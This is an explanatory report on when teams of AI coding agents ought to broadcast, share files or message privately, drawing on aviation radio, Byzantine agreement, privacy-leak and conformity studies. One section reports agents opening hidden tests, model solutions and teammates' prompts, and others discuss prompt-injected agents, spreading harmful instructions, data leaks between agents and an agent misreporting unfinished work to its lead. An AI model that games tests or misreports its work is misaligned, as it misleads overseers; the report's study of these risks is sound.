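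If both crews had been on the same frequency, the helicopter crew would have heard the airliner accept a change of runway that brought it towards the helicopter's route. The airliner's crew would have heard the helicopter report its position at a bridge. The NTSB concluded that hearing these calls "may have increased" the crews' awareness of the danger.

Parts of the controller's calls to the helicopter also failed to get through. The controller told the crew that the airliner was circling to the other runway, but the word "circling" is missing from the helicopter's cockpit recording. Seventeen seconds before the collision, the controller told the crew to pass behind the airliner. One of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds during that call, and the crew did not receive the words "pass behind".

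The NTSB includes neither the separate frequencies nor the blocked call in its probable cause or contributing factors, though it discusses both in its analysis and recommendations. The causes it puts first are the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach, the FAA's failure to review the route or act on warnings, and the air traffic system's reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. It also lists the helicopter crew's ineffective lookout, the tower's loss of awareness under a heavy workload, and the Army's failure to make pilots aware of altimeter errors, which led the crew to fly too high.

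The NTSB asked the FAA to evaluate the benefits and risks of using a common frequency whenever one controller covers both jobs, and to introduce equipment that warns of blocked calls. It did not go as far as recommending a single frequency. Some pilots had told investigators that separate frequencies spared crews irrelevant calls, and more traffic on one frequency would mean more blocked calls.

### Replacing what crews used to overhear

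Many aircraft now broadcast their position about once a second through a system called ADS-B. Aircraft with an ADS-B In receiver can show nearby traffic on a cockpit display, so crews do not have to work out its position from overheard calls. The airliner at Washington had no such receiver. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, a collision-avoidance system that used ADS-B In could have alerted its crew 59 seconds before the collision. The alert the crew received came about 20 seconds before the collision.

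A warning on a display helps only if the crew notices it. The helicopter crew had tablets that could have warned them 48 seconds ahead, but Army pilots did not usually watch their tablets on these low-level routes, and their helmets could not relay audio alerts. The NTSB therefore recommended receivers with alerts that pilots can hear. In February 2026, members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced *H.R. 7613* (2026), which would require certain aircraft to carry collision-prevention technology.

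Traffic displays cannot replace everything pilots hear on the party line. They show where an aircraft is, but not that its crew has just encountered windshear or been told of a new delay.

Keeping voice for urgent and unusual messages avoids some of the loss. In 1998, the National Research Council described a growing consensus for this division, and L3Harris still tells crews to use voice for urgent requests to fly around weather. Hansman and colleagues advised particular care near airports, where pilots valued overhearing most. Reading messages is also harder there. One corporate pilot told Professional Pilot that handling text messages on busy arrivals was "downright dangerous", although another called their experience of datalink 99% positive.

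Controllers have kept using voice near the runway, so years of datalink use provide little evidence about what would happen there without a party line. At higher altitudes, text is spreading to messages that other crews have found useful to overhear. L3Harris announced that some controllers would soon be able to text holding instructions, including the time when a crew can expect to continue. In the NASA simulator, crews decided to divert after overhearing such times.

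### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

An agent that sees an instruction meant for another may catch an error the sender missed, as happened at Austin. If the lead agent tells the fixer to change a tax rule the tester knows is correct, the tester can object only if it sees the instruction. But busy pilots missed calls, and an agent can likewise overlook one relevant line among hundreds. The Washington controller could hear both frequencies and still lost track of the danger, so an overseer who can read every private link may still miss what the agents would have noticed on a shared channel.

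An airline pays nothing extra when more crews hear a call, but a developer pays for the tokens each agent reads. A 500-token message uses 500 tokens if it goes to one agent and 3,500 if it goes to seven.

Agents also don't have to be listening at the right moment. A pilot who misses a radio call has to ask for it again, whereas the tester can search a stored channel for "rounding" when it needs the rule. Software can store two messages that arrive together, so they need not block each other. But an agent has to know what to search for, and the crews in the holding pattern had no reason to ask about other aircraft's delays until they heard about them.

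The aviation studies also assume that everyone on the frequency is trying to fly safely, so they offer little guidance on choosing a channel when an agent may have been compromised, for example by instructions that an attacker hid in a file it read. On a shared channel, a compromised agent can read what the whole team posts and mislead every agent at once. A private link limits its reach but hides its messages from other agents that might have spotted something wrong.

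## Deciding what the whole team should hear

On a shared channel, agents can learn things that nobody thought to tell them, and they all receive the same version of an instruction. But every agent has to read every message, which soon adds up to a lot of reading in a large team.

### What listeners can infer

People who hear the same conversation learn what the speakers said and who else knows it. A belief is mutual when everyone in a group holds it and knows that the others do too. Novick and Ward modelled such beliefs in *Mutual Beliefs of Multiple Conversants* (1993), using air traffic control as their example. In their model, two parties converse while others may overhear.

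*Contribution Graphs in Multiparty Discourse*, by Novick, Walton and Ward, adapts an earlier theory of two-person conversation to larger groups. In that theory, one person makes a contribution by presenting something, and the other completes it by accepting. For example, an air traffic controller tells a crew to descend, and the crew repeats the instruction. A second crew on the same frequency can hear both messages and learn where the first aircraft is going and that its crew has understood. But the second crew has not accepted anything, so the controller can't be sure that it was listening.

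If the agent fixing a fault posts the rounding rule in the shared channel, and the agent testing the fix replies that it has changed its invoices, the lead agent can learn about the fault and the new tests from those two messages. But only the tester has confirmed that it knows the rule. If the lead also has to act, the fixer should ask the lead to reply.

Researchers still use mutual beliefs to analyse how controllers and pilots communicate. Ogawa, Kanno and Furuta (2019), in *Modelling and simulation of cognitive processes in air-traffic control*, ran a simulation with data from the official report on the 1977 Tenerife accident, in which an airliner began its takeoff while another was still on the runway. The departing captain and the controller were speaking on a shared frequency, yet the captain apparently believed that he had been cleared to take off, while the controller believed that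 the aircraft was waiting.

A listener that knows a team's plan can infer much more. In *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing*, Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) built a monitor for a team of 11 to 20 agents that carried out a simulated evacuation. The agents predate language models and sent messages in a fixed format. Eight flew simulated helicopters, and others planned routes or looked up information about threats.

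Regular reports from all 11 agents would have been impractical, taking about 50,000 messages in a 15-minute run. Even reporting only changes would have taken about 2,000. The agents actually sent about 100, because their software compared the burden of sending each message with the risk of poor coordination.

The monitor inferred the rest from the team's plan, which listed the steps and the subteam responsible for each. When one transport helicopter announced that it was starting its part of the landing, the monitor treated it as more likely that the other transport helicopters had started too, and that the escorts had begun their part. Once it had recorded which steps the agents normally announced, it could also infer that one of those steps had probably not happened yet if no agent had announced it.

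Kaminka and colleagues compared the monitor's best estimate with the team's actual state at 22 to 45 points in each run. When the monitor tracked each agent separately, fewer than 4% of its estimates were right. When it also used information about teamwork, an average of 84% were right, and individual runs ranged from 72% to 97%. Five people who were new to the task read the same messages and averaged no more than 70% even on their best run. Kaminka, who knew the system well, was more accurate than the monitor in one of three runs and less accurate in the other two.

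The monitor still worked fairly well when messages were missing. When the researchers hid a random 10% of them, its accuracy fell by less than 8% in two of the three runs they tested and by slightly more than 10% in the third. Its inferences from silence were less useful in two runs where more agents crashed or stopped responding, because it had learned the usual pattern from a successful run. It also assumed that the agents were truthful, so these results don't show how well it would detect collusion.

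This monitor was outside the team and could have made the same inferences from copies of private messages. The experiment therefore supports keeping an overseer's copy as much as it supports using a shared channel. But teammates can make such inferences only from messages they receive.

### One version of every instruction

A sender using private links can tell two recipients different things. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease showed how hard it is for the recipients to resolve the conflict. Their smallest case has a commander and two lieutenants, and one of the three may be a traitor. Here, the commander could be the lead agent, and the lieutenants could be the fixer and the tester.

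The lead has to tell the fixer and the tester whether to round tax on each line of an invoice or on the total. The agents need a procedure that satisfies two conditions. If the lead is honest, every honest agent must follow its instruction. If the fixer and the tester are both honest, they must follow the same rounding rule, even if the lead is lying. The fixer and the tester can ask each other what the lead said.

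| Who is lying | Lead to fixer | Lead to tester | Tester to fixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tester | "Round on the total" | "Round on the total" | "The lead told me to round on each line" |
| The lead | "Round on the total" | "Round on each line" | "The lead told me to round on each line" |

The fixer receives the same two messages in both cases. If the tester is lying, the fixer has to round on the total, because that is what the honest lead said. It can't tell the cases apart, so it will also round on the total when the lead is lying.

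The tester has the same problem. When the lead is lying, it tells the tester to round on each line, and the fixer truthfully reports that the lead told it to use the total. The tester can't distinguish this from an honest lead and a lying fixer, so it rounds on each line. The two honest agents then follow different rules. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved that no procedure avoids this, however many messages the agents exchange.

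Adding a fourth agent solves the problem. Each of the three recipients tells the other two what the lead said and then follows the majority. This takes nine messages, three from the lead and six between the recipients. In general, a team needs at least 3m + 1 agents to cope with m liars over private links.

A shared channel is useful even for a team of three agents, such as a lead, a fixer and a tester. The lead posts the instruction once, and the fixer and the tester read the same text. The lead cannot give them different versions, and neither can mislead the other by misquoting it.

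This only works if the software shows everyone the same text. If the lead can edit a shared file, it can show the tester one rule and the fixer another an hour later. Instructions therefore belong in a log that agents can add to but not change, and agents need to ignore any private instruction that contradicts it. Teams that have to use private links can instead sign messages so that nobody can forge or alter them, as Lamport, Shostak and Pease propose. The fixer can then forward the lead's signed instruction to the tester, and if it conflicts with the one the tester received, the signatures prove that the lead sent both.

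Honest agents can be inconsistent too. If a lead agent has to write to each teammate separately, as in Claude Code's agent teams, it may leave a condition of a rule out of one message. Broadcasting the rule prevents this, but if the lead has it wrong, everyone gets the same mistake.

### What it costs to tell everyone

If each of N agents broadcasts one message to the other N − 1 agents, there are N(N − 1) deliveries in total, as Jha, Faria and colleagues point out in *s3* (2026). The last column of the table assumes each message is 500 tokens long.

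| Agents | Messages each agent receives | Deliveries in total | Tokens to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 6,000 |
| 8 | 7 | 56 | 28,000 |
| 16 | 15 | 240 | 120,000 |

When every message goes to the whole team, doubling the team more than quadruples the reading. Agents also process most messages more than once, because a language model processes its whole context again at every step, including all the messages the agent has received so far. AI companies reduce the cost by caching (storing the results of earlier processing) and charging less for text that has not changed.

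*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) lists the prices of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as $4 per million tokens for new input, $0.40 for cached input and $20 for output. At those prices, a team of eight would pay about 11 cents to read its 28,000 tokens for the first time. If each agent then took another 50 steps, the team would reread 1.4 million cached tokens for another 56 cents. Rereading would cost five times as much as the first reading, even though cached input is a tenth of the price of new input.

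If eight agents each broadcast one 500-token message, the messages would cost 8 cents to write, compared with 56 cents if each agent wrote separately to each of its seven teammates. Broadcasting is therefore the cheapest way to tell everyone something, but it wastes tokens if only one or two agents need to know.

Each message also gives the receiving agent another chance to make a mistake. If an agent gets one message from each teammate and has a 95% chance of receiving and recording each one correctly, it would have complete information 86% of the time in a team of four, 70% in a team of eight and 46% in a team of sixteen.

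Jha and colleagues let agents learn when to communicate. They trained teams of four small language models on a task in which each agent held one number and the team had to list all the numbers in order. By the end of training, the teams succeeded 93% of the time, and about 80% of them had settled on having each agent broadcast once. Early in training, teams that broadcast this way succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than teams that used direct messages. But all the methods the researchers compared worked poorly with sixteen agents.

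In a second task, each agent searched its own copy of the same maze, and the team succeeded as soon as one agent found the exit. The agents told each other which branches they had claimed or finished. Teams trained without messages succeeded 19 percentage points less often, and their agents repeated about twice as much of each other's searching.

In both tasks, the useful messages affected what other agents did next, either by completing a list or by sending them down a different branch. The evidence is limited to two artificial tasks, with one training run for each method and much smaller models than those in commercial coding tools.

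### When coding agents choose their own channels

Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, recorded how coding agents communicated in 1,902 runs, each a single attempt at a programming task. All the agents used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most runs had one to eight agents, and some had sixteen. The agents could message one teammate or everyone. The researchers prohibited, allowed or required the use of files for coordination, depending on the run. A run succeeded only if its code passed every hidden test.

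The researchers used two main kinds of task. In the distributed task, they split the specification of an order-processing program into four parts and gave them to different agents, so the agents had to pool what they knew. In the chained task, each agent wrote one or more steps of a calculation and had to agree with its neighbours on what they would pass along.

Larger teams sent many more messages. On the distributed task, the average number of messages per run rose from 6.1 with two agents to 28.5 with four and 71.3 with eight. On the chained task, the number of messages grew as team size to the power of 1.92, nearly quadrupling each time the team doubled.

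Much of this growth came from agents contacting each other for the first time. On the distributed task, an agent sent each teammate about three messages in a team of two, but 1.27 in a team of eight. First contacts tended to come early. In one set of runs, agents made 90% of them within the first fifth of the messaging period, although in another set the teams of eight took about three-fifths of the period to reach 90%. Afterwards, agents mostly kept up the contacts they had made.

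The largest teams mostly used broadcasts. On a chained task with sixteen steps, teams of eight and sixteen sent almost the same number of messages, about 47 per run. Between teams of eight and teams of sixteen, messages to a named teammate fell from 34.6 to 12.2 per run, while broadcasts rose from 12.3 to 34.0. Of the twenty teams of sixteen, twelve used only broadcasts.

Destefanis and Aste conclude that adding agents to the largest teams brings no extra messaging overhead. This is true of the number of messages sent, but not of the amount of reading. If every broadcast reaches every teammate, the averages imply about 121 deliveries per run for a team of eight and about 522 for a team of sixteen, over four times as many, even though the larger teams wrote no more messages.

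When agents had to use shared files to coordinate on the distributed task, teams of four produced about 25% fewer output tokens than when files were optional, and teams of eight produced about 42% fewer. The teams of eight also reread less, with cached input falling from about 10.5 million tokens per run to 6.6 million. When files were optional, these agents mostly repeated information in one-to-one messages, whereas they would need to write it in a shared file only once.

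Some of the 42% saving may be due to overstaffing. The specification had four parts, so half the agents in a team of eight had none. They sent 62% of the messages because they had to ask their teammates for everything. A team with enough work for everyone might save less.

On the chained task, the same rule increased output tokens by about 17% with four agents and 10% with eight. These agents already passed their work along in files, so requiring more files only added to their output. On the sixteen-step version, teams of sixteen succeeded every time with or without the rule, but they used 578,000 tokens per run with it and 333,000 without it.

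Similar tests are worth repeating, because identical teams can behave very differently. Destefanis and Aste ran many of their set-ups in two batches of ten runs. In the most extreme case, the teams averaged 31.4 messages per run in the first batch and 2.0 in the second. The chained task gave much steadier results.

### The rounding rule that ten teams never settled

One of the chained tasks was an eight-step invoice calculation. Teams of two and teams of four each succeeded in nine of ten runs. Teams of eight, with one step per agent, failed all ten.

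They all failed for the same reason. The agent calculating the tax had instructions to pass it on unrounded, and the agent formatting the invoice had instructions to round every figure once at the end. Together, these instructions made clear when to round, but each agent had only its own. In the smaller teams, one agent wrote both steps and could see that the steps fitted together.

The failures occurred even though all ten teams discussed rounding, sent more messages than the teams of four, and could have used shared files. Destefanis and Aste conclude that the teams failed because no agent was responsible for the boundary between the two steps. A shared channel lets everyone follow a discussion, but someone still has to make the decision and write it down. Giving one agent that job would be a sensible remedy, although the researchers did not test it.

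In other runs, the researchers gave two agents contradictory rules. On the distributed task, the agents disagreed about whether an order for zero items was valid, and the hidden tests accepted only one answer. Teams of two without a coordinator failed 37% of these runs, even though each agent could ask the other. A team could also fail by agreeing on the wrong answer, so this figure probably overstates how often teams failed to agree.

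Appointing a coordinator did not reliably help. Some teams had an agent whose prompt named it as the coordinator, but messages did not become concentrated on that agent, and these teams were no more successful overall. The prompt gave the coordinator no additional information or control over the channels.

### The search for the hidden tests

The records also show that agents looked for the answers. In the main experiment, the hidden tests and a model solution were in folders near each team's workspace. No prompt mentioned or prohibited looking for them. Agents opened the tests in 234 runs and the solution in 77. They opened a teammate's private prompt in 129 runs and read the shared message log in 52. The agents openly reported what they found.

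Destefanis and Aste then ran another 244 teams of eight with the real files moved elsewhere and decoys containing nothing useful in their place. Agents opened the decoy tests in 80% of these runs and a decoy of another agent's prompt in 66%.

Access to the answers does not seem to explain why shared files reduced messaging. In the main experiment, the reduction was larger in runs where no agent had opened files outside the workspace. Requiring shared files also greatly reduced messaging in the runs with decoys.

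The researchers could see the search because they logged which files the agents opened. Checking only the finished code would not have revealed it. The log did not include files that agents opened through the command line, so the true numbers may be higher.

Any folder that all the agents can open is in effect a shared channel, even if its owner didn't intend it to be one. Whoever sets up a team should therefore check the agents' file permissions as well as their messaging tools.

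### More messages, but no higher score

Samway and colleagues tested whether messaging improved the work of coding teams. In each of 200 tasks, a team had to recreate a program using its documentation and a working copy whose code the team could not see. A lead agent assigned the work and received each worker's report at the end. The researchers compared these teams with others whose agents could also message any active teammate while working.

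The table shows the results when the researchers told the lead to use workers for planning, programming and testing. Sol is the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, followed by Terra and then Luna, the cheapest. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Lead and workers | Messages to the lead, per task | Messages between workers, per task | Change in score with messaging |
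|---|---|---|---|
| Sol and Sol | 14.2 | 0.7 | +0.4 ± 1.2 |
| Sol and Luna | 12.4 | 0.2 | −1.3 ± 1.2 |
| Terra and Terra | 11.7 | 0.3 | −1.4 ± 1.5 |
| Terra and Luna | 12.8 | 0.3 | −3.5 ± 1.5 |
| Luna and Luna | 10.4 | 0.3 | −7.1 ± 2.3 |

In the all-Sol teams, 84% of messages went to the lead and 4% went from one worker to another. Encouraging the workers to collaborate raised messages between them from 0.7 to 1.0 per task. None of the teams scored clearly higher with messaging, and those with Luna workers scored lower. About half of the Luna workers' attempts to send a message failed, usually because they filled in the recipient incorrectly.

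Samway and colleagues point out that most messages were progress reports to a lead that would receive the results anyway. The workers' most common question was where to find the original program after one of them overwrote the team's copy. A line in a shared file would have answered it for everyone.

The lead did benefit from information it didn't already have. In separate runs without messaging, a Sol lead used Luna workers only to investigate the program. As the number of workers rose from two to sixteen, their combined reports grew from 17,000 to 75,000 characters, and the score rose by 2.2 points.

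This study tested direct messages, so it doesn't show whether broadcasts would have helped. The workers also had little reason to talk to each other, because the lead knew the whole task and tried to assign jobs that didn't overlap. In Destefanis and Aste's distributed task, no agent had the full specification, and nearly everyone talked to everyone else. A team's need for a shared channel seems to depend largely on how much of the necessary information its lead has.

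### Broadcast, shared file or direct message

The evidence supports having agents broadcast information that changes what other agents do next, put reference material in a shared file, and send everything else directly to whoever needs it. Nobody has tested this rule as a whole.

In the invoicing team, the fixer should broadcast that it is about to replace the tax module, because the others need to stop editing it. The specification, the agreed rounding rule and the location of the test data belong in a shared file, where agents can look them up. A question about one failed test should go directly to the agent that can answer it. Agents can send routine progress reports to the lead, or skip them if the lead will see the result anyway.

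Some information should be both broadcast and saved in a file. A new rounding rule, for example, changes what several agents do next, and they will need to check it later. The fixer can write the full rule in the shared file and broadcast a one-line notice saying where to find it. In a team of eight, if one agent broadcasts a 500-token explanation, the other seven read 3,500 tokens in total. With a 30-token notice they read 210, or 1,210 if two of them then open the file.

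A short notice also works well when the sender doesn't know who will be affected, as with the refund report. It should still name any agent that has to act, since even experienced pilots missed calls meant for others.

When a decision affects two agents' work, the lead should make one of them responsible for it before they start. That agent can discuss the details directly with the other and then write the result in the shared file. In the invoice calculation, either the agent calculating the tax or the one formatting the invoice could have been responsible, as long as both knew which one was.

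## Deciding what two agents should keep between themselves

A direct message spares other agents from reading something they don't need. Sometimes the sender also has to prevent them from reading it, because the message contains a secret, may be wrong, or would influence an agent that should make up its own mind. A sender may also be more candid with one recipient than with the whole team.

### Passwords, personal data and clients' information

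Suppose the fixer finds the rounding fault in an invoice that a clinic sent to a patient. The tester needs the amounts and tax codes, but not the patient's name or treatment. If the fixer posts the whole invoice on the shared channel, every agent receives the personal details and can repeat them in its own messages, files and reports.

*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, points out that people often overlook messages between agents because users never see them. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how much these messages reveal. Its 1,000 tasks cover healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, and each includes private records and a list of the fields the agents needed. Teams of two agents attempted the tasks with each of five models.

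In 68.8% of the runs, a message between the agents contained private information that the task did not require. The final answer contained such information in only 27.2% of the runs. An overseer who checked only the final answers would have passed 41.7% of the runs despite a leak between the agents or into their shared memory. In a separate test, a filter on final answers removed 98% of the leaks in those answers but none of the leaks between agents.

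These figures need some care because El Yagoubi and colleagues counted any unnecessary field as a leak, even if it only reached a trusted teammate. They also tested older models, whose rates ranged from 28.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.2% for Mistral Large. In a smaller sample without attacks, the rate was only 28% to 35%. They attribute the difference to the attacks in their main experiment, but attacks can't explain it, because the main runs without attacks leaked 69.3% of the time.

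*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) reused 485 of these tasks to test how a team's structure affects who receives private information. The teams started with two agents, and others with no right to the information were added. The table shows the results without any attack.

| Team | Runs in which private information reached an added agent |
|---|---|
| Two agents | 0% (there were no added agents) |
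| Seven agents, with one coordinator and six workers | 35.3% |
| Four agents that could all message each other | 45.6% |
| Seven agents that could all message each other | 44.1% |
| Ten agents that could all message each other | 44.7% |
| Seven agents in a hierarchy with two levels of coordinators | 49.9% |

The share of runs with any leak stayed between about 61% and 63%, so the larger teams leaked about as often but to more agents. The hierarchy did worst even though its workers had the fewest direct links, probably because the coordinators passed on what they received. Splitting a team into private links therefore does little to protect confidentiality if agents forward whole messages. Leakage also differed about 150-fold between software frameworks running the same team shape.

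A private link also does not stop an agent from telling the recipient too much. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) simulated 4,410 private conversations in which one agent held a person's details and the other played someone such as a landlord or psychiatrist. Agents revealed up to three times as much inappropriate information in six turns as in one. Models that shared more of the details necessary for the task also shared more inappropriate ones. Qwen3 4B shared 45.6% of the necessary details and 4.7% of the inappropriate ones, compared with 24.5% and 0.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

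The better control is to decide field by field what each recipient may have. Ogundoyin and Ikram built a filter that checks messages before delivery and disguises a private value only if the recipient has no right to it. The filter cut unauthorised disclosures from 96.7% to about 29%. Blanking out every private value reduced them almost as much, but preserved only 20.5% of legitimate disclosures, compared with 94.1% for the selective filter. Nearly all the remaining leaks occurred because the software failed to recognise the sensitive text.

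A secret is safest if the sender never has to write it down. Instead of sending the clinic's invoice, the fixer can send the tester a made-up one with the same amounts. A password should not appear in any message, private or shared, because it would stay in the recipient's context and in the transcript. The developer can instead provide a tool that logs in for the agent without showing it the password.

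### How far a false claim spreads

Suppose the fixer has misread the code and the program rounds tax correctly. In a team of eight, if the fixer posts the false claim on the shared channel, the other seven agents receive it at once. Over private links it spreads more slowly, but if each agent that believes the claim tells one more in every round, two agents believe it after one round, four after two and all eight after three. The delay helps the team only if somebody checks the claim in the meantime.

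Harmful instructions can also spread this way. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) cites an earlier experiment, Agent Smith, in which such an instruction passed from agent to agent even though the agents interacted only in random pairs.

Researchers have compared networks of different shapes, and none did best on every kind of task. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment called NetSafe that put one attacker among the agents. Chains, in which each agent is linked only to its neighbours, held up better on questions of fact and common sense, while networks in which every agent could message every other did better on mathematics. One plausible reason is that an agent can check a calculation by redoing it, so more links lead to more corrections, but it often has no way to check a factual claim.

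Chains look worse when errors build up gradually. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) tracked mistakes step by step and found that they accumulated steadily along a chain, but more slowly in a fully connected network and in a star, where all messages pass through one central agent. The star also settled disagreements fastest, though this doesn't help if the central agent is wrong.

Cutting links between agents blocks corrections along with errors. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility* cites work that found moderately sparse networks suppressed errors and still passed on useful information. This supports limiting who hears an unchecked claim, but it doesn't show which links to cut in a particular team.

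It makes sense for the invoicing team's fixer and tester to keep a surprising finding between themselves until the tester has reproduced it, and then broadcast it. An agent that reads web pages or customers' emails should also have limits on whom it can message, because those texts may contain malicious instructions. It can report to one agent, which passes on the facts the team needs and leaves out any instructions.

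The best argument against private links here is that they make a mistaken claim harder to correct once someone discovers it. On a shared channel, one correction reaches everyone who saw the claim. If agents sent the claim over private links, someone has to work out who received it and who passed it on.

### Keeping reviewers apart

Five agents review the fixer's repair, and each has a 70% chance of judging it correctly. If they judge independently, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. If they can see each other's verdicts, some may copy the first one.

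| Reviewers who copy the first | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 83.7% |
| One | 78.4% |
| Two or more | 70% |

Two reviewers who copy the first are enough to remove the whole benefit, because the three of them form a majority and the other two votes can't change the result.

The figure of 83.7% is a best case, because agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and even different models share some. Voting also lowers accuracy when reviewers are usually wrong. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of five is right 31.7% of the time.

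AI agents copy each other, though not always more than people do. In an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, people who judged the length of lines after hearing everyone else give the same wrong answer went along with it 32% of the time. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that models that could reliably solve the tasks alone conformed 10.4% of the time. But each model conformed most on the tasks that models found hardest, which are the tasks where a developer is most likely to want a second opinion.

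*Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen Van, Kieu Thi Thu and colleagues, 2026) examines how conferring affects a vote among agents. Three agents answered medical exam questions separately, read a report that combined their analyses, and answered again. When only one agent was correct and the other two agreed on a wrong answer, the correct agent switched to that answer in 59% to 72% of cases.

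After conferring, the agents were unanimous more often, but their agreement was a weaker sign that they were right. Given one question that the group got wrong and one that it got right, the agents' level of agreement identified the wrong one 62% to 69% of the time before they conferred and 54% to 57% afterwards, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. On the American exam questions, unanimous final answers were correct 81% to 94% of the time if the agents had agreed from the start, but only 58% to 63% if they had started out split two to one. An overseer who saw only the final votes could not tell these cases apart.

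Conferring did not improve accuracy either. On the American questions, it scored one to four points below a simple vote among five separate answers from the same model, and the vote needed fewer model calls. On the Vietnamese questions, there was no clear difference.

However, discussion can sometimes correct a group whose majority starts out wrong, which independent votes cannot do. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that groups did better when members followed a majority with a better answer than their own, and worse when the majority's answer was worse. Following a worse majority even once could wipe out the group's gain.

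Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, worked out when a group can recover. In their model, an agent that disagrees with the majority it sees may state the majority's answer anyway, with probability c. Having done so, it may also adopt that answer as its own, with probability a. Agents that see open disagreement sometimes reconsider, and γ measures how much more often this leads them to the right answer than to the wrong one. A small correct minority can grow only if c is below a critical value:

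c* = γ / (γ + a)

If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the critical value is about 0.55, so the group can recover from a wrong majority as long as agents hide fewer than about 55% of their disagreements.

Mansuri and colleagues tested nine language models on puzzles in which each agent held different clues. Discussion helped less when agents hid more of their disagreement. Asking agents to answer honestly increased the benefit of discussion, and asking them to value cohesion reduced it. When the researchers forced agents always to state the majority's view, the benefit almost disappeared. Switching off the models' step-by-step reasoning increased the benefit, because reasoning models were more likely to adopt the majority's answer as their own.

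The critical value appears in the model only when each agent sees at least three others. An agent that hears from one colleague at a time faces no majority, so a correct minority view has a better chance in a private conversation. This follows from the model's equations, not from a measurement.

Whether to keep agents apart depends on what each one knows. In these puzzles, the agents had to pool their clues to find the answer. Five reviewers with the same code and specification have much less to gain from talking before they reach their verdicts. Reviewers who hold different evidence can share it on the common channel and still keep their verdicts private.

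Each reviewer should send its verdict to the lead alone. Once all the verdicts are in, the lead can post them together and open a discussion only if they differ. Nguyen Van and colleagues found that skipping consultation when the first votes were unanimous changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points and cut the number of calls from nine to an average of between 4.5 and 7.0. The lead should also keep the first votes, since they are the better guide to whether a person needs to check the answer.

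### Whether senders are more honest in private

A second listener can make a sender either more or less truthful. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) gives a simple model of both effects. The sender knows which of two situations is true. Two listeners, Q and R, don't, and each chooses an action based on what they believe. Sending a message has no direct effect on the sender's payoff, and the listeners cannot check what the sender tells them.

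Let v₁ and v₂ be what the sender gains by convincing Q of the truth, rather than of a lie, in situations 1 and 2. A negative gain means the sender would rather lie. The gains with R are w₁ and w₂. Q can believe a private message only if neither v₁ nor v₂ is negative, and R can believe one only if neither w₁ nor w₂ is negative. In public, the sender must send both listeners the same message, so only its total gain in each situation matters. Both listeners can believe the message if neither v₁ + w₁ nor v₂ + w₂ is negative.

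The model produces five cases, which the table illustrates with made-up numbers.

| Case | v₁, v₂ | w₁, w₂ | Honest with Q alone | Honest with R alone | Honest in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One-sided discipline | 3, 3 | −1, −1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mutual discipline | 3, −1 | −1, 3 | No | No | Yes |
| Subversion | 1, 1 | −3, −3 | Yes | No | No |
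| No communication | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | No | No | No |

Farrell and Gibbons illustrate mutual discipline with a firm that wants a high credit rating and low wage demands. In private, the firm would tell the rating agency that business is good and the union that business is bad, so neither can trust what it is told. A public claim may be credible because a lie that helps with one audience hurts with the other. They illustrate subversion with letters of recommendation and summit meetings. A letter may be less honest if its subject will read it, and leaders who negotiate in public may only posture.

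Agents that care only about a correct invoice have no reason to lie on any channel. The model becomes relevant if an agent's instructions or training reward it for something else, such as appearing to finish its task. The fixer might then admit to the tester that a repair is unreliable but call it finished if the lead is listening, which would be subversion. If the fixer would rather blame the tests to the lead and the specification to the tester, a shared channel forces it to give both the same explanation. The lead can often check a claim by running the program, unlike the listeners in the model.

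Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, studied a committee that lost its privacy, the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to prepare the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had kept transcripts. The central bank soon agreed to publish them, along with transcripts of future meetings, after a five-year delay.

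Greenspan had warned that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The meetings did become more scripted and less interactive, and members cited more numbers. The economy was also changing, which could have contributed to these shifts, so Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with experienced ones. Newer members have more of a reputation to build, so publication should affect them more.

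The researchers found both good and bad effects. In discussions of the state of the economy, which members prepare for in advance, newer members began to use more figures and cover more topics relative to their experienced colleagues. This suggests that they prepared more, an effect economists call discipline. In the less scripted discussion of interest rates, newer members interrupted less, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language, which suggests conformity. Hansen and colleagues judged discipline to be at least as strong, because other members, and Greenspan in particular, became more likely to take up topics that newer members raised. This evidence measures influence on the discussion and can't show whether the committee set better interest rates.

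The study suggests that openness suits prepared reports better than rough ideas. The fixer and the tester could work through half-formed explanations privately, then post a finding with its evidence. This is the weakest part of the case for private links, because it relies on evidence from human committees and a model of self-interested speakers. An agent has no reputation to build, but it would have a similar reason to write for an audience if its developer rewarded or penalised it for how its messages read.

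### What to hide from the overseer

Most of these reasons apply only to other agents.

| Reason for privacy | Other agents | Overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets and personal data | Hide them from agents whose work does not require them | Blank out the secret itself, or restrict who can open the copy |
| Unchecked claims | Wait until another agent has checked the claim | Show everything |
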